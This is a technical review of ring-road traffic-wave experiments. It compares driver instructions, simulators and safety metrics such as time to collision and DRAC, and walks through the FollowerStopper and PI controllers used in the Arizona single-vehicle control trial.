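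An experiment with one person among 20 formula-driven vehicles can't show how people react to one another. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, put four people into the same traffic. Their line of eight vehicles consisted of three 1:14-scale cars on a model road and five simulated cars. Automatic controllers drove four of the eight, and people drove the rest, three using gaming wheels and one in a full cab with a motion platform. The vehicles went round a course equivalent to 245 m, but they followed a leader with a set speed, so this was not a closed ring.

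When the leader's speed dipped by about 3 km/h, the automated vehicles reduced the disturbance, while the human drivers, especially the last in the line, amplified it. In a second test, the leader slowed from 10 km/h to 1 km/h. Three collisions followed, even though the drivers knew about the slowdown in advance and the team had advised them to drive fairly conservatively.

Dong and colleagues see the collisions as a sign that the automatic controllers do not make the whole line of traffic safe. The simulators may also have contributed. The leader braked very gently, taking about nine seconds to slow down, and drivers in real cars rarely collide at that speed. Judging distance on a screen is hard, and one of the four saw the road through a camera on a miniature car. A comparison run without automated vehicles would have helped here too.

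Miniature cars have some physical imperfections that software cars lack, and in Dong and colleagues' tests their speeds varied more. *Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with nine miniature vehicles on a circular track 6.77 m in circumference. At a scale of 1:14, each vehicle had the equivalent of about 10.5 m of full-size road, the same as in the 2008 experiment. But even scaled up, the ring was much shorter than the 2008 one, so the longest waves would not have fitted on it.

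Better simulators can make the driving feel more natural. Fraunhofer ITWM's *RODOS®* mounts a real car body on an industrial robot arm inside a projection dome 10 m across, so the driver feels the car brake and accelerate. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician who worked on the Arizona trial, is a guest researcher at this German institute. According to idw's September 2026 announcement, *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau*, the group is using the simulator to study how human driving, automation and traffic flow affect one another, including what drivers themselves can do to keep traffic steady.

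### People in cars, and what they are told

Only people in real cars risk a real collision, and they react to everything a driver normally sees, hears and feels. Trials with them are also the most expensive. The Arizona trial needed 22 cars with data loggers, a driver for each car and a marked-out track.

Drivers' behaviour also depends on the instructions they are given. In Arizona the drivers were university employees who had completed safe-driver training. Stern and colleagues asked them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic, without tailgating, but to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" whenever a gap started to open.

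The organisers gave this instruction so that the drivers would not smooth the waves themselves. A driver who leaves a long gap can roll slowly towards a jam instead of stopping, and the cars behind then slow down less. If several people had started doing this halfway through a run, perhaps after guessing the purpose of the experiment, the wave would have shrunk and the controller would have seemed responsible. Because the drivers closed gaps both before and after the controller came on, only the controlled car was being driven to smooth the traffic.

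The drawback is that the Arizona drivers were not typical. Koerten and colleagues, who gave no such instruction, measured average speeds of at most about 4 m/s in a simulator, on a ring of almost the same size, compared with about 7.5 m/s in Arizona. They attribute the difference to the Arizona drivers' unusually small gaps. If the cars were 5 m long, the average gap with 21 cars was about 7.5 m on both rings. At their average speeds, the Arizona drivers covered that distance in about one second and the simulator traffic in nearly two.

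In the 22-car example, such an instruction can make the test harder. If every simulated driver wants a time gap of 0.8 seconds instead of 1 second, the drivers go faster, because the track length and the number of cars fix the average distance between cars. The uniform-flow speed rises from 4.8 to 6.0 m/s. Each driver then enlarges the worst ripple by 3.7% instead of 3%, so the controlled car has to cut that ripple to 47% of its size instead of 53% to pass the strict test.

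In this model, traffic with eager, gap-closing drivers is harder for the controller to smooth and has more room for improvement. A controller that smooths it would probably smooth traffic with more relaxed drivers too, but the improvement would be smaller because relaxed traffic has weaker waves. Percentage improvements measured with gap-closing drivers therefore don't carry over directly to ordinary drivers.

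Other teams gave quite different instructions:

| Experiment | What the drivers were to do |
|---|---|
| Sugiyama and colleagues, cars | Follow safely and try to maintain cruising speed |
| Tadaki and colleagues, cars | Aim for 30 km/h, otherwise drive normally and take no risks |
| Stern and colleagues, cars in Arizona | Drive as in rush hour and close any gap that opens |
| Koerten and colleagues, simulator | Steer and use the pedals, with no instruction about gaps |
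| Dong and colleagues, simulators | Drive fairly conservatively |

A report on a live experiment should give the drivers' instructions word for word, as the Arizona paper does, because their attitudes can change the result as much as they did on the first day in Nagoya.

### Do people drive differently behind an automated car?

All the simulated drivers described so far follow a controlled vehicle exactly as they would any other vehicle. Several studies reviewed in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) suggest that real drivers behave differently. In a field experiment, Soni and colleagues found that people followed an automated car more closely and accepted smaller gaps in front of it, which the researchers attributed to drivers exploiting its cautious behaviour. Rahmati and colleagues also measured shorter time gaps behind an automated car, along with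 more variation in the follower's speed. Wen and colleagues found much the same in records from Waymo's self-driving cars.

The same review cites Millard-Ball's theoretical argument that if an automated car always gives way, everyone else does best by taking the gap, so taking advantage of such cars should become common. A single-lane ring cannot test this because nobody can cut in. It can only show whether people follow more closely or less steadily.

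Drivers can follow automated cars more closely without having changed their habits, simply because those cars are steadier to follow. In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used simulations and data from Lyft's automated cars to examine three explanations that don't involve changed habits. The cars may have been in different traffic situations when the data were collected. Automated cars also vary less in how they drive, and their driving style differs from people's. All three contributed to the shorter following times.

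In a ring simulation, a good car-following formula already covers the driver directly behind a controlled vehicle if that driver responds only to how the vehicle moves. If knowing that the vehicle is automated also changes the driver's behavior, the formula needs different parameters for that driver. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, designed a simulator experiment to separate the two effects. Participants followed a lead car that looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style, in all four combinations.

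*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites road data in which people followed trucks and vans more closely than cars, perhaps because they could see less of the traffic ahead. Researchers who use a tall vehicle as the controlled car in a ring experiment could mistake this effect for a reaction to automation. The paper also notes that most experiments compare traffic with and without automated vehicles but do not vary their share, so they show little about how driving habits might change as such vehicles become common.

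The Arizona drivers knew which car was automated. Stern and colleagues told them that it would switch between manual and automatic control, and that they should concentrate on driving and not try to guess which was on. A change in attitude at the moment of switching is therefore less likely to explain the smoother traffic. In one of the three tests, a trained person drove at a steady speed in place of the algorithm, and the waves still shrank, so the damping cannot depend entirely on how people feel about automation. However, despite the instructions, people may have driven differently near that car throughout, in both modes.

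On a ring with one controlled vehicle, such a reaction would probably have little effect on stability, because only one driver directly follows it. In the 22-car example, if that driver alone shortens the preferred time gap from 1 second to 0.8, the limit on what the controlled car may pass on tightens by less than one percentage point. If controlled vehicles were spread through the traffic, each would have a follower who might react the same way. Dong and colleagues leave how people drive around automated vehicles to future work with their testbed, which can put several human drivers behind different controlled vehicles at once.

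## Measuring flow, speed, spacing and safety

Nearly every result of a ring experiment, whether the drivers are human or simulated, comes from the position of each vehicle over time. The change in position gives the speed, the change in speed gives the acceleration, and the distance to the vehicle ahead, minus a car length, gives the gap. Only fuel use needs a separate instrument or model.

A simulator gives exact vehicle positions, but positions measured on a real track have small errors that grow with each step of the calculation. A recording can therefore be accurate enough to calculate average speeds but too inaccurate to judge safety.

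### From video to speeds and gaps

Fangyu Wu, Stern and colleagues report in *Tracking vehicle trajectories and fuel rates in oscillatory traffic* that the 2008 experiment recorded each car's position three times a second, to within half a metre. Speeds calculated from such data can be wrong by 3 m/s, about a third of the drivers' target speed. The laser scanner in the Nagoya stadium improved the resolution to 0.16 m.

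For their own eight runs in Arizona, Fangyu Wu and colleagues put a 360-degree video camera costing less than $400 at the centre of the circle. Their software builds a picture of the empty track from the typical colour of each point over 15 seconds. It subtracts this picture from every frame to isolate the cars, because a method that detected only movement would lose any car that stopped in a jam. It then cuts out an image of each car and finds the best match for it in each successive frame.

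In the last step, the team fitted smooth curves to the positions, typically through hundreds of points at a time. One pixel covers about 7 cm of track, and the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, so unsmoothed speeds jump in steps of 2 m/s and accelerations in steps of 61 m/s². Smoothing reduced the typical error to 0.11 m in position and 0.09 m/s in speed.

The researchers checked the positions against hand-labelled frames and the speeds against one car's instruments, but they had nothing to check the accelerations against. Smoothing also flattens short, sharp braking, so two teams that smooth the data differently could count different numbers of hard stops in the same video.

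Data loggers in the cars recorded fuel flow and speed. The logged speeds were about 0.2 m/s too low on average and less precise than those from the video. Fuel records were missing for five cars across the eight runs.

Fangyu Wu, Stern and colleagues published the data from these runs in *The Arizona Ring Experiments Dataset (ARED)* (2018). Stern and colleagues published the data and code from the trial with a controlled car. Anyone can therefore recalculate the results with different definitions.

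### Mean speed, its spread and throughput

The two basic measures use every speed reading from every vehicle in a chosen time window:

mean speed = sum of readings / number of readings

speed standard deviation = √[sum of (reading − mean speed)² / (number of readings − 1)]

Mean speed alone can't reveal a wave. The mean is 5 m/s whether every car moves at 5 m/s or half the readings are 10 m/s and half are zero. The standard deviation is zero in the first case and about 5 m/s in the second.

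However, the standard deviation of speed also rises when all the cars change speed together. If the whole ring speeds up steadily from 5 to 7 m/s, the standard deviation is about 0.6 m/s even though there is no wave. To detect waves, Stern and colleagues instead calculated the spread in speed between cars at a single moment, and counted traffic as having a wave once this spread exceeded 2.5 m/s.

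The standard deviation can also make slow traffic look smooth. Two of the eight Arizona runs show this, both before anyone tried to smooth the traffic. Drivers only had to follow safely in one run, but also had to close gaps in the other.

| Instruction | Cars | Mean speed (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | Fuel per car (litres per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow safely | 22 | 2.37 | 0.55 | 2.23 |
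| Also close gaps | 19 | 7.68 | 0.96 | 3.90 |

The slower run has the smaller standard deviation of speed, but it is 23% of the mean speed, compared with 13% in the faster run. A wave threshold of 2.5 m/s would be no use in the slower run because it is higher than the mean speed.

Throughput on a ring follows directly from mean speed:

throughput = (number of cars / track length) × mean speed

Throughput in the 22-car example at 4.82 m/s is about 1,470 vehicles an hour, as given earlier. The number of cars and the track length don't change during a run, so throughput and mean speed always change by the same percentage, and a 10% gain in both should be counted as one result. The same applies to vehicle miles travelled, one of the measures in *The Lord of the Ring Road*, which is the number of cars times their mean speed times the duration of the run.

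Mean speed and throughput give different comparisons only when the rings have different densities. In the table above, the faster run had 3.2 times the mean speed of the slower one but only 2.8 times the throughput, because it had fewer cars.

### Fuel and braking

Fuel use should be measured as total fuel divided by total distance. Fuel per hour is misleading because a car that barely moves uses little fuel in an hour. The slower Arizona run used less fuel per hour than the faster one, but dividing by mean speed gives about 26 litres per 100 km for the slower run and 14 for the faster.

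Researchers use models to estimate fuel use in simulations. Poudel and colleagues used one that is based on a European emissions handbook and treats every vehicle as the same type of passenger car, but the Arizona fleet included pickup trucks, minivans and a hybrid. If simulated drivers accelerate more gently than real ones, the simulation will probably also underestimate how much fuel stop-and-go waves waste.

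Poudel and colleagues report fuel economy in miles per gallon, where higher is better. Percentage improvements look larger in this unit than in fuel per kilometre. For example, a 40% cut in fuel per kilometre is a 67% rise in miles per gallon.

For braking, Stern and colleagues counted events per vehicle-kilometre:

braking rate = average over all cars of (number of braking peaks / kilometres driven)

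A peak in deceleration counts if it exceeds a threshold and the deceleration then drops by more than that threshold before the next peak. Each run has its own threshold, set to the typical variation in deceleration while waves were present and uncontrolled. Counts from before and after the controller comes on can be compared within a run because the threshold is the same, but equal counts from different runs may reflect braking of different strengths. The measure also counts a firm press on the brake the same as an emergency stop.

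### How quickly waves fade, and how much room that takes

Time to stabilise is the time from switching on the controller until speed variation falls below a threshold. Poudel and colleagues treat traffic as stable once the standard deviation of the average speed is below 0.2 m/s, the noise level in their simulated drivers.

This rule is flawed if taken literally, because a fully formed wave travels round the ring with little change in shape, so the average speed of all the cars stays nearly constant while individual cars stop and start. It's safer to measure the spread in speed between cars at each moment and require it to stay low for at least a full lap. The threshold also needs to be looser for real drivers, since even the smoothest stretch of the Arizona trial had a standard deviation of 0.64 m/s.

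A short time to stabilise doesn't always mean a good outcome, because traffic can settle quickly at walking pace. Some runs may never stabilise, so they have no time to include in the average. Omitting them would make the controller look better than it is, so papers should report the number of failures alongside the average.

The largest gap is the greatest distance between the controlled car and the car ahead during a run. It matters because a long gap encourages other drivers to cut in on a highway and slows everyone on a ring. The maximum doesn't show whether the gap lasted two seconds or the whole run, so a good report also gives the average gap.

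Papers also define spacing differently. On the 22-car ring, the distance from one front bumper to the next is 11.82 m, and the gap between cars is 6.82 m. Poudel and colleagues used the traffic simulator SUMO, whose manual page *SSM Device* defines "spacing" as the gap between cars minus the gap a driver keeps when stationary. With SUMO's default stationary gap of 2.5 m, the spacing would be 4.32 m.

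The wave attenuation ratio compares the cars on either side of the controlled one:

wave attenuation ratio = 1 − (speed drop of the car behind / speed drop of the car ahead)

If the car ahead slows by 2 m/s and the car behind slows by 0.5 m/s, the ratio is 0.75, because the car behind avoided three quarters of the slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the car behind didn't slow at all, and a negative ratio means it slowed more than the car ahead. To measure the ratio, Poudel and colleagues waited until traffic was stable, then abruptly slowed the car ahead to 3 m/s for two seconds.

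That test uses one brief shock. A controller that absorbs a two-second shock may still pass on much of a slower disturbance, such as the fastest-growing ripple in the 22-car example, which repeats about every 24 seconds. When several controlled cars drive in a row, the ratio measures their combined effect, so it isn't comparable with the ratio for a single car.

### Time to collision and the braking needed to avoid one

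Crashes are far too rare in ring-road experiments to measure safety by counting them. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of about 7.5 crashes per million vehicle miles on local roads in California. At that rate, 22 cars driving for ten minutes at 7.5 m/s would have a crash about once in 2,000 runs. Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, calculated from how vehicles move.

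Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two cars would touch if neither changed speed:

TTC = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

Suppose a car travelling at 5 m/s is 6 m behind one travelling at 3 m/s. The gap closes at 2 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 3 seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, TTC is infinite.

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that would just prevent the collision. Braking at a rate d removes the closing speed of 2 m/s in 2/d seconds. The average closing speed during that time is 1 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 2/d metres. To keep this within 6 m, d must be at least 0.33 m/s². In general,

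DRAC = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

SUMO's manual has this formula, but papers differ. The EnduRL paper by Poudel and colleagues leaves out the factor of two. *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management*, a simulation paper, subtracts the squares of the two speeds instead of squaring their difference. The same two cars then get three different results:

| Source | Formula | Result (m/s²) |
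|---|---|---|
| SUMO | (closing speed)² / (2 × gap) | 0.33 |
| Poudel and colleagues | (closing speed)² / gap | 0.67 |
| *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management* | (leader's speed² − follower's speed²) / gap | −2.67 |

If Poudel and colleagues calculated their results with the printed formula, all their DRAC values are twice as high as they should be. Their percentage comparisons would still hold, because the factor of two cancels out. The error in the third formula doesn't cancel out. If both cars went 10 m/s faster, they would need the same braking, but the formula would give −9.3 m/s².

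Both measures assume an instant response. SUMO offers a version of DRAC with a reaction time, one second by default. With that delay, the gap in the example shrinks to 4 m before braking starts, and the required deceleration rises from 0.33 to 0.5 m/s².

TTC and DRAC can both miss tailgating. If a controlled car followed its leader at 2 m on the 22-car ring, traffic would move steadily at 5.05 m/s. TTC would be infinite and DRAC would be zero because the gap would stay constant. But if the leader braked to a stop and the controlled car braked equally hard more than 0.4 seconds later, they would crash. A safety report therefore also needs the time gap, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed.

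### Which values count as dangerous?

Thresholds for time to collision vary widely. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, uses 1 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event. A comment in SUMO's source code gives 1.5 seconds as critical, although the program records events from 3 seconds down. *Enhancing traffic safety analysis with digital twin technology* treats anything below 3 seconds as a conflict, and Poudel and colleagues use 4 seconds.

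The danger also depends on the closing speed, because DRAC equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. At a TTC of 3 seconds, a closing speed of 2 m/s requires gentle braking of 0.33 m/s², while 20 m/s requires 3.3 m/s², almost the 3.4 m/s² that SUMO's developers cite as critical. A TTC threshold from highway research may therefore be too strict for a slow ring. It also doesn't account for severity, and a collision at 2 m/s does much less damage than one at 20 m/s.

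Measurement errors limit which recordings can support these calculations. If the speed errors of two cars are independent, the typical error of 0.09 m/s in the Arizona video becomes 0.13 m/s in the closing speed. In the example, that changes the TTC from 3 seconds to between 2.8 and 3.2. With the 2008 data, an error of 3 m/s could make two cars at a steady 6.8 m gap appear about two seconds from a crash.

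### Worst cases, and the cars behind

A single near miss barely changes the average safety values for a ten-minute run. Reports should therefore give the lowest time to collision (TTC) and the highest deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), along with the total time each car spent beyond the chosen thresholds. The total time helps distinguish a real hazard from one bad reading.

The lowest time-to-collision (TTC) depends on how many cars and how much time it covers. Even if 22 cars all drive alike, the lowest TTC among them will usually be lower than that of a single car chosen in advance. Poudel and colleagues reported worst cases for the controlled vehicles and, for the all-human ring, apparently the worst case over all the cars. Some of the safety advantage of a single controlled car could therefore come from comparing one car with 22. Comparing the same position on the ring with and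 without the controller would avoid this.

Researchers also need to check safety for the cars behind. Suppose the controlled car brakes from 5 to 3 m/s to match its leader, while the driver 6 m behind is still going 5 m/s. The controlled car's time to collision (TTC) is infinite, but its follower's is 3 seconds. A controller that brakes sharply could therefore look perfectly safe if researchers measured only the controlled car's TTC.

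A simulation without collisions is weak evidence that a controller is safe. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the default driver model should never let the gap fall below the standstill distance. With time steps of a tenth of a second, the simulated drivers also react almost immediately. The simulator's safety checks can also override dangerous speed commands, so an unsafe controller may seem safe until the experimenter turns the checks off.

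If two cars collide, SUMO by default moves the rear car to the next stretch of road. On a ring, that jump could help break up a jam, so papers should state the collision settings and the number of collisions.

### Do these measures predict crashes?

The best recent evidence concerns hard braking on public roads. Li and colleagues compared hard braking by cars using navigation on Google's Android Auto to ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes, even after the team allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes.

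The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California. The braking data came from a single recent month, so they cover a different period from the crash records.

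Comparing places can't show that reducing hard braking would reduce crashes. Li and colleagues describe a freeway stretch near San Francisco where two ramps lie within 100 metres of each other. It has over 70 times the average rate of hard braking on California freeways and had more than 80 crashes in ten years. The ramps probably cause much of the hard braking and many of the crashes, and a controller that smoothed the braking wouldn't change the ramps.

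*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight intersections with traffic lights, where hard braking was strongly correlated with rear-end crashes over four and a half years. This is relevant to single-lane rings because rear-end crashes are the main risk there, but drivers at traffic lights brake for reasons that don't exist on a ring.

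The case for TTC is more disputed. *Enhancing traffic safety analysis with digital twin technology* reports that several studies have validated TTC and DRAC as predictors of crash risk in simulations. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that such measures depend on fixed assumptions about how cars will move, and that nobody has calibrated them directly against real collisions.

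*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that surrogate measures can rank situations by severity but can't give the absolute risk of a crash. It notes that many encounters with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds end safely. This seems the most sensible view for ring experiments. If one controller has a much higher worst-case TTC than another in the same traffic, and doesn't tailgate, it is probably safer, but a 50% higher TTC doesn't mean 50% fewer crashes.

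### A protocol for a fair test

1. Choose the measures, thresholds and time windows before the first run. The Arizona percentages, for example, compare traffic with waves to the best stretch of control, and other windows would have given different results.

2. Leave out the start, when the cars accelerate from rest, and let waves form. Use a fixed rule to decide when a wave is present, such as a threshold for the spread of speeds between cars.

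3. Include a comparison without the controller. In a simulation, run the same random seed (the number that determines the noise) twice, once with the controller and once with a simulated human in its place. On a track, switch the controller off again and see whether the waves return, as they did in two of the three Arizona tests.

4. Repeat the test with different seeds and report the spread of results. *The Lord of the Ring Road* averages 10 runs for each setting. Poudel and colleagues used 10 for time to stabilise but only 5 for their main results. With 5 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average, and with 10 it extends 0.72. A learned controller also needs several separate training runs, because each may produce a different controller.

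5. Compare the result with both the all-human ring and uniform flow:

share of possible gain = (speed with controller − all-human speed) / (uniform-flow speed − all-human speed)

Cars in Poudel and colleagues' all-human ring averaged 3.58 m/s at 81 cars per kilometre. The Intelligent Driver Model gives a uniform-flow speed of 5.34 m/s at that density, assuming cars 5 m long. A controller that raised the average to 4.5 m/s would improve on human driving by 26% and achieve about half the possible gain. On a real track, researchers can only estimate the uniform-flow speed, using the cars' speed after they finish accelerating and before the first wave forms.

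## Hand-designed controllers and the Arizona track trial

Researchers usually compare a learned controller with two hand-designed ones, FollowerStopper and the PI controller with saturation. Stern and colleagues tested both on a real ring in Tucson, Arizona, each time controlling the speed of one car among 20 or 21 human drivers. Both controllers try to drive at the average speed of the traffic, but depart from it when the gap to the car ahead gets too short. The PI controller also does so when the gap gets too long.

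### Why a steady speed weakens a wave

Suppose the car ahead is in traffic waves, alternating between eight seconds at 9 m/s and eight seconds at 3 m/s. A car following at a constant 6 m/s covers the same distance every 16 seconds. The gap between them grows by 24 m while the leader is fast and shrinks by 24 m while it is slow. The drivers behind the steady car have no speed change to react to.

The method works only if the car's steady speed matches the average speed of the traffic ahead. A faster car closes the gap until it has to brake, and a slower one holds everybody back. The method also takes a lot of room, since 24 m is almost a tenth of the Arizona track.

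### FollowerStopper

An operator or another program gives FollowerStopper a set speed, U. The controller commands that speed when the gap is long enough and a lower one when it isn't. Three boundaries decide which rule applies:

boundary = base distance + (closing speed)² / (2 × deceleration)

The closing speed counts as zero if the car ahead is pulling away. The Arizona parameters were:

| Boundary | Base distance (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Boundary when closing at 2 m/s (m) |
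|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.83 |
| x₂ | 5.25 | 1.0 | 7.25 |
| x₃ | 6.0 | 0.5 | 10.00 |

The second term is the distance a car needs to lose its closing speed at a constant rate. A car 10 m behind its leader and closing at 2 m/s can lose that speed at 0.5 m/s² and end up 6 m behind.

Let w be the leader's speed or U, whichever is lower. The commanded speed is then:

- 0, if the gap is at most x₁
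- w × (gap − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁), if the gap is between x₁ and x₂
- w + (U − w) × (gap − x₂) / (x₃ − x₂), if the gap is between x₂ and x₃
- U, if the gap is longer than x₃

For example, suppose the set speed is 7.5 m/s, the controlled car is going 7 m/s, the leader is going 5 m/s and the gap is 8 m. The closing speed is 2 m/s, so the last column of the table applies and the gap lies between x₂ and x₃. The commanded speed is 5 + 2.5 × 0.75/2.75 = 5.68 m/s. It would be 2.35 m/s at a gap of 6.5 m and zero at 5 m. The command doesn't jump at any boundary, and at x₂ it equals the leader's speed.

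With 21 cars on the Arizona track, the average gap was about 7.6 m. In smooth traffic the gap therefore stayed above the 6 m boundary, so the controller commanded the set speed.

*Followerstopper Revisited* (Bhadani, 2025) describes a step that earlier papers left out. Twenty times a second, a small program moves the set speed towards the requested speed at a limited rate. It also keeps the set speed between 1 m/s below and 2 m/s above the car's current speed. Without this step, an operator who raised the requested speed from 4 to 12 m/s would make the car lurch forward.

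Another controller turns the commanded speed into pedal movements, braking only when the car is at least 0.25 m/s too fast. In tests, the car took about 0.8 seconds to complete most of a 1 m/s slowdown and about 1.6 seconds to complete most of a 1 m/s speedup. Simulations in which the car reaches the commanded speed instantly leave out this delay.

Bhadani, Piccoli and colleagues explain where the parameters came from in *Dissipation of Emergent Traffic Waves in Stop-and-Go Traffic Using a Supervisory Controller*. They took 4.5 m as the shortest acceptable gap after ring runs with human drivers only. Their paper gives the decelerations in the opposite order from the table, with 0.5 m/s² for the innermost boundary. This is probably a mistake, because the innermost boundary would then lie beyond the outermost one at closing speeds above 1.5 m/s. The trial paper and Bhadani's later paper both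 use the table's order.

The boundaries depend on the closing speed but not on the car's own speed. A steady gap of 6 m takes 0.8 seconds to cover at 7.5 m/s but 0.2 seconds at 30 m/s, so the same parameters would be dangerous on a highway. Koerten and colleagues used the Arizona track length and number of cars in their simulator study because the parameters were tuned for that ring.

Bhadani, Piccoli and colleagues do not formally prove that FollowerStopper prevents collisions. In the first phase of control in Arizona, when the waves were still strong, the car sometimes decelerated at 1 m/s² or more, but the gap stayed above 4.5 m.

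### The PI controller with saturation

The second controller calculates its own set speed. "PI" stands for proportional-integral, a standard type of industrial controller that responds to both the current error and the accumulated past error. "Saturation" refers to the limits that take over at short and long gaps.

The controller first averages the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, roughly one lap. It then adds up to 1 m/s to catch up if the gap is long:

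target = average speed + 1 m/s × (gap − 7 m) / 23 m

The fraction can't go below 0 or above 1, so the catch-up term starts at a gap of 7 m and reaches its maximum at 30 m. The next step compares the gap with a safety distance, which is 4 m or the distance covered in two seconds at the closing speed, whichever is longer:

a = (gap − safety distance) / 2 m, again kept between 0 and 1

b = 1 − a/2

new command = b × [a × target + (1 − a) × leader's speed] + (1 − b) × old command

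Suppose the average speed is 5.7 m/s, the car and its last command are both at 5.5 m/s, and the leader is 5 m ahead at 4 m/s. At a closing speed of 1.5 m/s, the car gains only 3 m on the leader in two seconds, so the safety distance is the 4 m minimum. That makes a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, and the new command is 0.75 × 4.85 + 0.25 × 5.5 = 5.01 m/s.

When the gap exceeds the safety distance by 2 m or more, the controller does not use the leader's speed and moves the command halfway to the target speed at each step. Within the safety distance, the command equals the leader's speed. FollowerStopper is stricter and commands a full stop at any gap below 4.5 m.

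The published formula for the safety distance uses the leader's speed minus the controlled car's, which would lengthen the distance when the leader pulls away. The team presumably meant the closing speed, which this report uses. Stern and colleagues link the speed term to the recommended two-second following distance, but that rule usually multiplies two seconds by the car's own speed, which would give 12 m at 6 m/s.

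A 38-second average makes sense on this ring. The Arizona waves moved backwards at about 9 m/s, so a car averaging 5.8 m/s met the wave roughly every 17 seconds, or about twice in each averaging period. Delle Monache, Liard and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback control algorithms for the dissipation of traffic waves with autonomous vehicles*, point out that past speeds are informative only if more waves are coming, as they are on a ring, where the same wave keeps returning. Stern and colleagues expect that on a highway the car would need speed data from vehicles further ahead.

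A weakness of this method is that the controller bases its target on the car's own average speed, which jams lower, rather than on the speed traffic could reach without the wave. Only the catch-up term raises the target above that average, and it starts at a gap of 7 m, which was also the average gap with 22 cars on the Arizona track.

### Linear adaptive cruise control and bilateral control

Two other hand-designed rules also serve as comparisons, although neither was part of the Arizona trial. Linear adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen time gap, T, plus a standstill distance:

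acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill distance − T × own speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

This is already a straight-line rule of the kind used earlier to test stability. Putting its coefficients into that test gives a simple condition for not amplifying ripples:

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.6, a time gap of 1 second fails the test and a gap of 1.5 seconds passes. Delle Monache and colleagues cite field experiments suggesting that commercial cruise control may amplify waves.

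However, a car that shrinks a ripple doesn't necessarily shrink it enough to calm a ring. With the 1.5-second setting, the car still passes on about 94% of a ripple that repeats every 24 seconds, while the limit for the controlled car in the 22-car example was about 53%.

Bilateral control also uses the car behind:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap ahead − gap behind) + k₂ × (leader's speed + follower's speed − 2 × own speed)

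The controller adjusts the car's speed to bring it midway between the cars ahead and behind and to match the average of their speeds. If the car ahead brakes while the car behind is still going fast, the controlled car slows less sharply than an ordinary car would in its place. The rule needs a rear-facing sensor, and a human driver who follows closely causes the controlled car to move closer to the car ahead.

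### How the Arizona team ran the trial

The team marked out a single-lane circular track, 260 m in circumference, on a flat parking lot. It was longer than the 2008 track because American cars are bigger; those in the trial averaged 4.8 m in length. The controlled car was a Ford Escape Hybrid with a laser scanner on the roof that measured the gap to the car ahead.

The person steering this car kept it half a car's width outside the other cars' circle to make emergency swerves easier.

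Each run began with the cars stationary and evenly spaced, and an air horn signaled the drivers to start. Once a wave had formed, FollowerStopper took over the controlled car's speed in one run, a trained driver tried to hold a set speed by hand in another, and the PI controller took over in a third.

Accounts of the trial's date differ. Bhadani gives December 2016, but the team made a related set of runs in July 2016. In their slides, *Controlling Stop and Go Traffic with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, Stern, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported a temperature of 107 °F (42 °C) during the experiments, which suggests summer.

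The published results compare the period with waves with the best period of control in each run:

| Measure | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | PI with saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on the ring | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.1 → 14.5 | 21.8 → 17.1 | 26.3 → 20.7 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
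| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |
| Change in throughput | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

### FollowerStopper at four set speeds

The set speed in the FollowerStopper run came from an expert who watched the whole ring from above and changed it every minute or so:

| Time (s) | Set speed (m/s) | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
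|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79–126 | none, waves present | 3.31 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 126–222 | 6.5 | 1.69 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 222–292 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 292–347 | 7.5 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 347–415 | 8.0 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| 415–463 | 7.5 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| 463–567 | none, human driving | 1.44 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

According to Bhadani, the controller took 30 to 35 seconds to have a visible effect. At 6.5 m/s the wave shrank but didn't disappear. Traffic was smoothest at 7.5 m/s, when the controlled car hardly needed to slow down.

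The set speed of 8.0 m/s was higher than the traffic could sustain. The controlled car kept catching up with its leader and then had to slow down, which started a new wave. When the expert went back to 7.5 m/s, the wave weakened again, but throughput was 7% lower than in the first period at that speed. This second period lasted only 48 seconds, so the controller spent most of it dealing with the wave left over from the faster setting.

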